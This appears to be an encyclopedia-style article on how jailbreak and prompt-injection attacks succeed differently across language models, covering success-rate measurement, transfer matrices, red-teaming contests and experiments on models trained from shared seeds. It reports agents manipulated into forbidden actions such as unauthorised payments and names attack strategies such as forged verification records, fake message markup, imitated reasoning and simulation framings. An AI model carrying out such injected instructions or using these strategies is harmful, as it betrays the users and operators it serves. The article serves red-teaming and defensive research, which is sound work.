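# Model-specific attack generation: how language models differ in the prompts that break them, and how red teams use the differences

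## What it means for an attack to be specific to a model

Model-specific attack generation means writing adversarial prompts to suit one particular language model rather than to work on any model. Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime, but some wordings get past this training. Those wordings differ from one model to the next, and anyone who knows the differences, whether a tester or a criminal, can use them.

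A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. It is usually a modified request. *Jailbroken* (2023), an early study, defines the attack as submitting a modified version of a forbidden prompt in the hope of getting an on-topic answer to the original. Many jailbreaks are templates, fixed text into which any request can be inserted, so one template can produce hundreds of prompts.

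Prompt injection is text placed in a message, web page, file or tool output that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), an article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. This works because a model predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper on an automated attacker, calls the CV case indirect injection. In direct injection, the user types the overriding instruction into the chat.

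Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent or for research, to find its failures. In AI, this often means searching for inputs that induce undesirable behaviour, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes in its glossary. People can do this search themselves or use an attack generator, a program (usually a language model) that writes adversarial prompts. An attack has transferred when it was found on one model (the source model) and also succeeds on another (the target model).

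### What a success rate measures

A judge decides whether an attack worked. The judge may be a person, a second language model or a simple rule, such as a search for stock refusal phrases. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that succeed. A common variant, ASR@k, counts a case as a success if any of k attempts succeeds.

Counting a prompt as successful when any of k attempts succeeds gives much higher numbers than the success rate of a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) show that this chance is 0.98 when p is 0.01 and k is 392. They took the 392 from a published comparison that scored one method at 0.89 and its rival at 0.31, but gave the first method 392 responses per request and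 the rival only one. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) draw ten responses to each prompt, and call the mean judge score the jailbreak's strength and the highest score its success.

The success rate per attempt is the better measure for comparing models, because repeated attempts hide the differences between them. Suppose a prompt succeeds on 30% of attempts against one model and 5% against another. After 50 independent attempts, it will almost certainly have broken the first model at least once, and there is a 92% chance that it will have broken the second.

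The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks with 50 requests against three open-weight models. Translating the request into languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time when the judge only checked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when a language model also scored how specific and convincing the answer was. On Vicuna, one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into English.

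Their results also show that the best attack on a model can depend on the judge, so "the best attack on Llama 2" is meaningful only for a given judge. Against Llama 2, translation ranked first under the phrase search, prompts that a second model refined in rounds ranked first under a trained classifier, and a nested fictional story ranked first under the language-model judge.

A judge's errors can make two models appear to differ when their true attack success rates are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. In their example, two models both have α = 0.5 and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46. This happens because the judge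 more often mistakes failures for successes on the first model's answers and more often misses real successes on the second's.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automated judges against 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy was on average only slightly better than chance and varied by attack and model. The human labellers saw only responses that one automated judge had already flagged as harmful. These are harder to judge than ordinary output, but they are also the responses that a reported success rate counts.

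### The vulnerability profile and its three parts

A model's vulnerability profile lists, for each prompt x in a fixed set of attack prompts, the probability v_m(x) that x breaks model m on a single attempt. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) estimates each probability by drawing 20 responses and computing the share of coherent responses that are not refusals. With 20 responses, the estimate of a true rate of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.10, so a modest gap between two models on one prompt is weak evidence that they differ, but a pattern over thousands of prompts can be strong evidence.

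Any set of profiles splits into three parts around an overall average μ:

v_m(x) = μ + s(x) − r(m) + i(m, x)

Here s(x) is the general strength of the prompt, which is how far its average success over all the models lies above μ. The term r(m) is the general robustness of the model, which is how far the average success of all the prompts on it lies below μ. The interaction, i(m, x), is the remaining extra success or shortfall specific to this prompt on this model.

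An attacker facing a given model can choose only the prompt x, since μ and r(m) are fixed. The best prompt is the one with the largest s(x) + i(m, x). If the interaction i(m, x) were zero everywhere, there would be no benefit in fitting the prompt to the model, because the prompt with the highest s(x) would be the best one against every model. Knowing the target would then help the attacker only to estimate how many attempts to plan for.

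An interaction between model and prompt makes it useful to tailor attacks to each model only if it is large enough to change which prompt works best. Success rates cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1, so a model that refuses nearly everything has rates close to 0 for all prompts. The differences between prompts are then smaller than on other models, which counts as a statistical interaction even when the prompts rank in the same order.

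Safety benchmarks often summarize a model's safety as a single number. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) does this with a statistical method used to design school examinations. The probability that model m responds safely to test item j is σ(a_j(θ_m − b_j)), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. θ_m is the model's general safety, b_j is the item's difficulty, and a_j is how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones. The formula has no term specific to a pairing of model and item. If a_j varies between items, their ranking by probability of a safe response can differ between models, but only because θ_m differs, so two models with the same general safety must have the same profile.

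*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah et al., 2026) fitted the same formula separately to each of eight benchmarks, with as many as 192 models, and then examined how many underlying abilities the results had in common. One ability explained 47% of the variance between models, and three explained 77%. These results count against ranking models on a single scale of safety, but they don't measure the interaction among jailbreaks, because the benchmarks also cover truthfulness and the needless refusal of harmless requests.

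*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, from running 30 published attacks against 10 models with one judge. On average, the attacks succeeded 29.5% of the time against GPT-5.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, and 9.13% of the time against OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, a gap of 20 points. On attacks that disguise the request as code or a formal specification, the rates were 65.2% and 2.1%, a gap of 63 points. Without any interaction between model and attack, the gap would have been about 20 points for every kind of attack.

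The ranking of attacks by success rate also differed between models. The most successful attack on GPT-5.1 worked 94% of the time but never worked on GPT-OSS-120B, where a different attack succeeded 82% of the time. Attacks differ in how many attempts they make, so comparing models on the same attack is safer than comparing one attack with another. Some models have no such peculiarities, such as the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, on which every attack worked at least 50% of the time.

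How often a model breaks and which prompts break it are therefore separate questions. Chang and colleagues compare profiles by their correlation, which does not depend on r(m). They also point out that nearly all models refuse the plainest harmful requests and give way to the strongest templates. That alone makes any two profiles agree to some extent, and s(x) accounts for this agreement.

### Three aims, and an example

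An attacker with several target models can choose among three kinds of attack. A universal attack uses the single prompt with the highest average success rate across all the models. A matched attack uses the most successful prompt for each model. In a weakest-model attack, the attacker chooses both the model and the prompt, taking the pair with the highest success rate among the models they can reach.

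The success rate cannot fall from the first aim to the third, because the best prompt for a model does at least as well on that model as any shared prompt, and the highest of several rates is at least as high as their average. How much the rate rises depends on the models' profiles.

Suppose there are three templates and three models, with these success rates per attempt:

| Template | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Average |
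|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Best for each model | 0.60 (B) | 0.30 (A) | 0.50 (C) | 0.47 |

Template A is the best universal attack, with an average success rate of 0.30 across the three models. Using the best template for each model (B for X, A for Y and C for Z) raises the average to 0.47. An attacker who can also choose the model uses B on X and reaches 0.60, twice the universal rate.

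The gain from matching templates to models comes from the interaction between them. The overall average success rate is 0.26. Template B's average is 0.01 below that and model X's is 0.06 above it, so without an interaction B would succeed on X at a rate of 0.31. It actually succeeds at 0.60, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 0.29. Without any interactions in the table, A would come first on all three models, so matching would gain nothing.

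A red team that tried only template A would report that the three models are equally robust. But with the attack that suits each model, the success rates are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.50. To match attacks to models, the attacker has to know which model is which. If they send B to Y by mistake, it succeeds at a rate of 0.05, a sixth of A's rate on Y.

The rates that Nguyen and colleagues measured with their language-model judge allow the same calculation on real models. The best single attack, which rewrites the request using persuasion techniques, averaged 52.7% over the three targets. Choosing the best of the eight attacks for each target raises the average to 60%, and choosing the target as well gives 100%, on Vicuna. Matching the attack to the target therefore added about 7 points, and choosing the target added another 40 because one of the three models was very weak. The 7 points are probably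 an overestimate, since the highest of eight noisy rates tends to be high partly by chance, and the attacks did not all have the same number of attempts.

Much published work looks for universal strings, since finding one string takes less work than finding many. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) lists its reliance on universal strings as a limitation, because strings made for a given model could work better on it.

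### History

All the target models in the 2022 and 2023 studies below are long superseded, so the attack success rates reported don't describe any current system. In February 2022, when testers mostly wrote their test cases by hand, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) used one language model to test another. The first model wrote questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot, and a trained classifier judged the replies, finding tens of thousands of offensive ones. Later that year, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), from Anthropic, released 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four types. Its finding about r(m) was that the type trained on human feedback became harder to attack as it grew, while the other three showed no trend.

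In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (July 2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues automated the search for suffixes, strings of text that an attacker appends to a request, that would work on many requests and across models. They tuned suffixes on two small open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, then tested them on commercial models with 388 requests. At least one suffix worked on 86.6% of the requests for GPT-3.5, 66.0% for PaLM-2, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. They suspected that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's output. Adding Guanaco to the search raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it on GPT-4 from 34.5% to 29.1%. As tuning continued, transfer to other models rose at first, then fell as the suffix overfitted to the models it was tuned on.

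In 2023, optimised suffixes drew attention because they transferred between models at all. Later work focused on how unevenly attacks transfer. Angell and colleagues call transfer inconsistent and unpredictable. Wallace and colleagues, who trained their attacker to probe each model for its particular weaknesses, list difficulty in transferring among the faults of optimised suffixes. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, compared attacks and found that the one that transferred best succeeded about 43% of the time on average. Direction also mattered, since prompts built against a well-defended model could fail on that model and still break a weaker one. An average like 43% doesn't show whether attacks failed because the prompts were weak, because the targets were robust, or because the prompts were a poor match for those particular targets. Distinguishing these causes requires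 a transfer matrix, a table of success rates with source models as rows and target models as columns.

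## Human attacks replayed across many models

Red-teaming contests supply attacks for large transfer matrices. Organisers pay people to break a set of models, then rerun the prompts on other models. Three contests from 2025 and 2026 led to such replays. Their targets were agents, language models that act through tools such as email or a payment system. An attack usually had to make the agent do something its instructions forbade. Attacks often carried over between models in replays from two of the contests, but rarely in those from APort Vault, a contest about bank payments.

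### Two contests on one platform

Gray Swan, an American AI security company, runs an online platform where people compete for prizes by attacking models. Between 8 March and 6 April 2025 it hosted the Agent Red Teaming challenge, whose results appear in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, such as a medical assistant that must not open another patient's records. Competitors could attack the agent in the chat or hide instructions in data it would read, and hidden instructions succeeded nearly five times as often. Automated judges scored the attempts, and human experts settled appeals. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once in every scenario. By Gray Swan's count, between 1.47% and 6.49% of chats ended in a successful attack, depending on the model.

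For the replay, the organisers filtered the successful attacks with a stricter judge and took up to five for each pairing of model and scenario, 4,700 in total. They ran these on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. One attack per scenario broke 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten per scenario broke close to 100% on most models. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the contest, Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer between models.

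In the transfer matrix, attacks that had worked on robust models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also broke many others. Weak models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, were vulnerable to attacks that had worked on almost any other model. Models from the same developer, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, also tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks.

Gray Swan's next large contest of this kind, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, allowed only hidden instructions. According to results published in March 2026, 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent carry out the harmful action, which a program checked, and leave no sign of the attack in the agent's reply to the user, which a language model checked. This standard was strict, but competitors could see the whole conversation, which a real attacker usually can't.

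Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers left four trial scenarios out of their main results. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in each of the other 37, and Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of them.

The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, up to nine for each pairing of model and scenario, on the 13 models and two others. On Opus 4.5, 2.5% of them worked. On Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, 53% did. The averages hide large differences between sources:

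| Model on which the attacks succeeded in the contest | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

### Why the matrix is lopsided

The 44 attacks that broke Opus 4.5 worked on every other model at least 44% of the time, while none of the 276 that broke Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse the contest, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that attacks transfer from robust models to less robust ones but not the other way. The organisers' explanation is that an attack must exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions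 to get past strong safety training, and that other models share this weakness.

That may be true, but the asymmetry would appear even if it weren't. Only strong prompts break a robust model, so the successful prompts collected from it are almost all strong. Those collected from a vulnerable model are mostly weak, because people write more weak prompts than strong ones.

Suppose competitors send 10 strong prompts and 90 weak ones to two models, one robust and one vulnerable. The strong prompts succeed 40% of the time on the robust model and 70% on the vulnerable one. The weak prompts never succeed on the robust model and succeed 30% of the time on the vulnerable one. The gap between the models is 30 percentage points for both kinds of prompt, so the interaction i(m, x) is zero and neither model has a weakness of its own.

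Four prompts succeed against the robust model, all of them strong, and they work on the vulnerable model 70% of the time. Against the vulnerable model, 34 prompts succeed, only seven of them strong, and the 34 together work on the robust model about 8% of the time. The difference in transfer rates comes entirely from the general strength of the prompts, s(x), and the general robustness of the models, r(m).

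The way the contest worked probably widened the gap. Opus 4.5 failed in only 13 scenarios, so all the attacks credited to it come from those 13, which may well be easier to attack on every model. Competitors also carried prompts from one model to the next. Successes on several models, including DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2, rose steeply once someone found a template that worked widely. The matrix may therefore list Opus 4.5 as a source of prompts that had already broken several other models.

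The 2025 matrix has the same problem. OpenAI's o3 was added to that contest late, when competitors could already draw on prompts that had worked on other models, and the attacks credited to o3 were among those that transferred best.

Reuse also limits what we can learn from either contest about model-specific attacks. The platform hid the models' names, so competitors couldn't start from what they knew about a particular model, and the 2025 prizes rewarded total successes. Those rules encouraged competitors to try one good prompt on every model. Someone who studied a single model for a week might find attacks that work only on that model, but would probably win less prize money.

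Uneven effort is a smaller concern for the ranking of the models. Opus 4.5 received 12,000 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Pro 19,600, and the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of all activity. But attacks did not succeed more often against models that more people attacked, and the ranking hardly changed during the contest. The individual rows of the matrix are less reliable. The row for Opus 4.5 is based on 44 attacks, and a few people could have written most of them.

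Many attacks also failed when the organisers reran them on the model they had originally broken. For the Claude and GPT models, 50% or more worked again, but far from all. Each attack was rerun only once, so a prompt that succeeds half the time would often be recorded as a failure. The 44–81% range for attacks from Opus 4.5 therefore doesn't directly measure how many are specific to that model. If half fail on another model, a similar share may also fail when rerun on Opus 4.5.

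Some of the matrix is hard to explain by strength alone. Attacks from Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on Opus 4.5 more than 10% of the time, while attacks from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 worked at most 5% of the time, although the GPT models were also hard to break. Attacks from the two Claude models made up 7% of the replayed set, but the published rates imply that they accounted for more than half of the successes on Opus 4.5. That fits a weakness that the two Claude models share and the GPT models lack. At least 95 attacks on Qwen worked on none of the closed models, though these could just be weak prompts.

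### Strategies that suit some models

The Arena's organisers had a language model label each attempt with the strategies it used, four on average, and reduced the labels to 27. The most successful strategy overall was text that imitates the model's own reasoning, which succeeded in 4.3% of attempts. It ranked among the top three for OpenAI, Claude and open-weight models alike. Fake markup, which imitates the boundaries between messages, worked especially well against the OpenAI and Claude models. The open-weight models were more susceptible to strategies that did not rank near the top overall.

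These family differences are suggestive at best. Most of the 27 strategies succeeded between 3% and 4.3% of the time, so a small change can reorder them. One person sending hundreds of versions of the same idea can also move a strategy's average, and the organisers did not correct for this. In the replay, imitated reasoning worked 27% of the time and fell behind three strategies that worked about 30%. The organisers think this may be because models format their reasoning differently, which would be a model-specific effect in a strategy that otherwise works across models. They ran most models with reasoning switched off, so the ranking could differ with it on.

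The models differed more clearly in which kinds of agent work left them vulnerable. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer screen and 8.9% when it called tools directly, while most other models were weakest when calling tools. Gemini's poor result in the contest came largely from the screen-based scenarios. Which model looks weakest also depends on the mix of attacks. Gemini was the most vulnerable model in the contest, but in the replay, which used a different mix, 45% of the attacks worked on it, compared with 53% on Qwen3 VL and 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier.

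### Near-universal templates

Both contests turned up templates that worked in many places with small changes. To find them in the Arena's data, the organisers converted each successful prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They linked prompts with very similar vectors and kept the groups that covered at least three scenarios.

| What the template does | Prompts | Scenarios | Models |
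|---|---|---|---|
| Presents the situation as a simulation with a control panel | 63 | 21 | 9 |
| Poses as a formal document that replaces the usual guidelines | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Uses visual formatting to make new rules look important | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| Assigns the model an invented ethical mode | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Opens with harmless content, then adds commands | 19 | 3 | 9 |

The organisers and CAISI interpret these groups as a sign that models share weaknesses. The simulation template is good evidence for that, since it worked on several developers' models and in about half of all the scenarios. But the last column counts every model that at least one prompt in the group broke, so no single prompt necessarily broke all nine. The 21 scenarios and nine models make 189 pairs, and the 63 recorded successes can cover at most a third of them. One competitor wrote all 63 simulation prompts, and three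 others each wrote one of the next three groups, so the groups don't show how often competitors would discover such templates independently.

Even a widely successful attack can suit some models better than others. One template from the 2025 contest broke 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. Llama was one of the models most vulnerable to transferred attacks overall. If only the template's strength and the models' robustness mattered, the template should have broken more scenarios on Llama.

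### APort Vault and its weak transfer

In March 2026 the Canadian company APort Technologies opened a public contest with $6,500 in prizes for tricking a live banking agent into sending simulated money where it shouldn't. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 attacks from the contest on 14 models from eight developers. Unlike the two Gray Swan replays, this one included failed attacks as well as successful ones.

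The contest had five levels. At Levels 2 to 4, the agent could pay only recipients on an approved list, with further limits at the higher levels. An attack succeeded at these levels if money went to someone not on the list. Uchibeke determined this from the record of executed payments, so no judge had to interpret the agent's answers. Uchibeke founded APort, which develops a check that blocks forbidden payments before they go through. The study also tests that check, but all the figures below come from runs without it, and others can recount them from the published data.

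Uchibeke replayed 2,809 attacks from Levels 2 to 4. When Uchibeke sent each attacker's full series of messages, 73 attacks produced a forbidden payment on at least one model. Of these, 33 worked on only one model, 28 on two, 8 on three, 3 on four and 1 on five. When Uchibeke sent only the attacker's last message, 10 attacks worked, each on a single model.

Few people were behind these successes. Attacks from one contest session led to 67 of the 140 forbidden payments across both kinds of replay. In 103 attempts, all at Level 2, the attacker included a forged record showing that the recipient had already passed a check. These attempts led to 111 of the 113 forbidden payments at Level 2 in the full-conversation replay.

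The trick worked on both DeepSeek models, on GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max, and on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. It never worked on the three Claude models, the two Gemini models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 or OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra. This difference between model families is much sharper than any in the Arena's strategy rankings. OpenAI's models are in both groups, so the developer alone doesn't determine whether the trick works. Part of the difference may also come from outside the models, because OpenAI's input filter stopped some prompts before they reached GPT-6 Astra.

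### Why the results conflict

Competitors in the Arena had to get both the harmful action and a reply that concealed it, which is more than APort Vault required, so a lenient definition of success does not explain why attacks transferred so well in the Arena. The use of a language model as judge is also unlikely to make enough difference to explain it. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scored the same attacks on 19 models with a language-model judge and with fixed rules, and the average success rates were 19.6% and 15.4%, respectively.

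The definition of failure matters far more. At Level 4, 809 of 1,293 prompts made all 14 models request a payment. All of those payments went to the approved recipient, which the agent's instructions allowed, so Uchibeke rightly does not count them as successful attacks. Counting them would make transfer in APort Vault look almost complete.

The task explains some of the conflict. APort Vault's attackers talked to the agent directly, and in the 2025 contest direct attacks worked much less often than instructions hidden in data. The agent also had an explicit list to check each payment against, while the Arena's scenarios gave attackers many kinds of action to aim for. The set-up can also matter a lot. At APort Vault's Level 5, no payment was allowed, but the agent's instructions told it to call the payment tool and promised that a guard would step in. With the guard absent, 386 of 853 attacks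 led to a payment on at least one model, and 13 attacks did so on 13 models. As Uchibeke points out, these numbers mostly measure obedience to the instructions, but they also show that the same models can fail together when the set-up pushes them all towards the same action.

Newer models are another part of the answer. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in both the Arena and APort Vault, and most of the other APort Vault models are newer. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports a replay of attacks from the 2025 contest that had worked on several models. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and 100 attempts succeeded in 4.8% of cases. Both rates are far below those of 2025, when one attempt could break 20–60% of scenarios. However, the replay used only hidden instructions, in 19 scenarios, and Claude models had been near the best possible score on it for several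 releases.

Some models from other developers are still easier to break. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from a newer benchmark of hidden instructions. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time on Claude Opus 5, 16.5% on Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can also make a particular strategy much less effective. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), a version of the imitated-reasoning attack worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time.

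Rankings of newer models need careful reading because they still depend on the source of the attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a Gray Swan test that replays 85 recorded agent sessions to a new model and adds an automated attack. The report warns against firm comparisons between models, since the attacker trained against Claude models and a session recorded with one model can make another behave oddly.

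*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's largest contest yet opened on 20 October 2026. It offered $300,000 in prizes for hidden-instruction attacks and added new scenarios each week until 2 November. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that models had become much harder to break since the first contest in 2024, and that fewer people now had the skill to do it. On 1 December, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes a benchmark for hidden instructions. Success rates for each model can show whether models are getting more robust, but a new transfer matrix would be needed to show whether the remaining attacks still work across models.

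The choice of attacks probably explains most of the apparent conflict. The Arena's replay began with attacks that had already worked somewhere. APort Vault's figure of 73 in 2,809 includes all the attacks that never worked on anything, so it is not a transfer rate in the Arena's sense. Limiting the Arena's attacks to past successes raised the success rate about fivefold, from 0.5% to 2.5% on Opus 4.5 and from 8.5% to 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

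We can apply the same restriction to APort Vault's counts. The 73 attacks produced 130 forbidden payments across the 14 models. If each of those 130 successes is a source with the other 13 models as targets, there are 1,690 chances to transfer. The published counts imply that 160 of these succeeded, a transfer rate of about 9.5%. An attack picked at random from the whole set had about a 0.3% chance of working on any given model, so an attack that worked on one model was nearly 30 times as likely as a random one to work on another. The 9.5% rate is below the 15–50% that Zou gives for the 2025 contest, but within the range of the Arena's matrix. It also depends mostly on one trick from eight sessions, so it is weak evidence about attacks in general.

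Chance may account for much of what remains. Uchibeke ran each attack once per model in each kind of replay, so an attack that works only occasionally will seem to fail on most models. The 103 attempts with the forged record made 721 pairings with the seven susceptible models, and 111 of those pairings (about 15%) led to a forbidden payment. If every pairing had an independent 15% chance of success, about 71 of the attempts would work on at least one model and about eight would work on three or more. The actual counts for all attacks at Levels 2 to 4 were 73 and 12.

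APort Vault's results could therefore come from one weakness that half of the models share and that an attack exploits only on some attempts, rather than from a separate weakness in each model. Running each attack ten or twenty times on each model would help to distinguish these explanations, because an attack specific to one model would keep working on that model and keep failing on the others.

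## Experiments on models that share a training history

The models in the contests came from different developers and differed in size, training data and safety training. When an attack worked on one model and failed on another, researchers couldn't tell which difference was responsible. Chang and colleagues built a set of 150 small models that differ from one another only in known ways. They also drew 20 responses from every model to every prompt, which avoids much of the noise in single replays.

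### The design

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, which produces a base model. In post-training, the base model learns to answer questions and refuse harmful requests. Both stages involve random choices, which developers control with a number called a seed. In this study, the pretraining seed sets the model's initial weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the order of the documents. The post-training seed sets only the order of the training examples.

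The 75 base models, each with 1 billion weights, came from DataDecide, a public collection made for comparing training data. It covers 25 data recipes, each with its own sources and filters, and includes three pretraining runs per recipe that differ only in their seed. Chang and colleagues post-trained each base model twice, with two seeds but the same safety data, and tested the resulting 150 models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public benchmarks. The tests produced more than nine million responses, and another model labelled each one as a refusal or not.

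Any two of the 150 models share a pretraining run and differ only in the post-training seed, share a data recipe but not a run, or share neither. If the training data determined which jailbreaks work, models from different runs on the same data would have nearly the same vulnerability profile. If random variation between runs mattered more, only models from the same run would have closely matching profiles.

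Even two identical models would not correlate at 1, because 20 responses give only a rough estimate of a success rate. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues split each model's responses to every prompt into two sets of ten and calculated the correlation between the two resulting profiles. If that correlation is h, the reliability of the full profile is ρ = 2h / (1 + h), by a standard formula. The corrected correlation between models a and b is then r / √(ρ_a ρ_b), where r is the raw correlation. For example, if both reliabilities are 0.945, a raw correlation of 0.930 becomes 0.984.

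The correction seems to work. When the team repeated the post-training of twelve models with the same seeds, the raw correlation between each model and its copy was about 0.945, and the corrected correlation was almost exactly 1.

### The run matters more than the data

| Measure | Same pretraining run | Same data, different run | Different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 75 | 300 | 10,800 |
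| Correlation of profiles | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Correlation after removing template and request effects | 0.946 | 0.421 | 0.365 |
| Correlation of template rankings | 0.980 | 0.741 | 0.713 |
| Chance that a prompt that works at least 90% of the time on one model also does on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |

Changing only the post-training seed hardly changes which jailbreaks work on a model. A new pretraining run lowers the correlation between two models' jailbreak results by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. In all 25 recipes, the correlation was highest for models that differed only in seed and lowest for models that differed in both run and data. Chang and colleagues had preregistered the prediction that the data would matter at least as much as the run.

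Data had a small effect except in one recipe, which kept only the 3% of documents that a quality classifier scored highest. Its models correlated at 0.647 with models trained on other recipes. For that recipe, the data mattered almost as much as the run. Many of the other recipes are different filters or mixtures of the same few text collections, so the 0.032 may understate how much two developers' data can differ.

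The team used 1,212 prompts, each of which put one of 300 requests into one of 91 templates. Some prompts work better than others on most models, which makes the models appear to agree. To remove this effect, the team estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to get past each model, then subtracted both. In the remaining success, which is specific to each pairing of template and request, models from the same run still agree almost completely, but models from different runs agree much less.

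This remainder is narrower than the interaction i(m, x). The team made the estimates separately for each model, so subtracting them also removes any special weakness a model has to a whole template. That kind of weakness is more useful to an attacker because it can be exploited with any request, and it shows up in the template rankings. These rankings correlate at 0.741 between different runs on the same data, so the runs differ in which templates work as well as in the finer details.

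### Training again from the same seed

Chang and colleagues tested whether models from the same pretraining run agree because they share a seed. They pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed, with the same initial weights and document order. After post-training, the reruns correlated with the original and with each other at 0.844 on average. With the same recipe, the correlation was 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models from the same run. Repeating the seed therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap between those two figures.

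The reruns diverged because parallel calculations on graphics processors don't always give exactly the same result, and training amplifies the differences. In a separate test, the weights of two runs with the same seed differed by a few millionths after the first step and by about 2% after 100 steps. By the end of training, the weights of the full reruns were about 94% as far apart as those of runs with different seeds. Sharing only the initial weights or only the document order had no detectable effect on which jailbreaks worked.

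A model's weaknesses therefore depend partly on chance during training, so its developer could not expect to reproduce them by running the same code again.

Chang and colleagues traced about half of this chance difference between runs to a single quantity inside the model. Earlier research had found that refusal depends heavily on one direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. For each prompt, the team measured how far one model's activations lay along that direction, then set a model from another run to the equivalent value while it wrote its answer. Across 12 such transfers, this closed 49% of the gap between the two models' correlation and the correlation between models from the same run. Assigning the values to the wrong prompts made the two models less alike. These tests covered only one data recipe.

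### What changes for a tester

The same template, out of 91, was the most successful on both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run and 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. The 27% should be compared with 67% rather than 100%, because each template's success rate comes from only 5 to 24 prompts, and noise or a new post-training seed can change the order of two nearly tied templates.

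The larger one template's lead over another, the less often their order reversed on a second model. For leads of 10 to 20 percentage points, the order reversed 2.2% of the time on a model from the same training run and 25.3% of the time on a model from a different run on the same data. For leads above 20 points, the figures were 0.05% and 8.9%. A red team that tests a single model can be fairly sure of its ranking of templates for that model, but much less sure of it for a retrained version.

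However, the prompts that worked best on one run worked nearly as well on others. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked most often on one model and tried them on other models. Those prompts worked only about 7% less often on a different run with the same data, and 8% less often on one with different data. Between different runs on the same data, only 0.2% of prompts, or about seven per pair of models, worked at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% of the time on the other.

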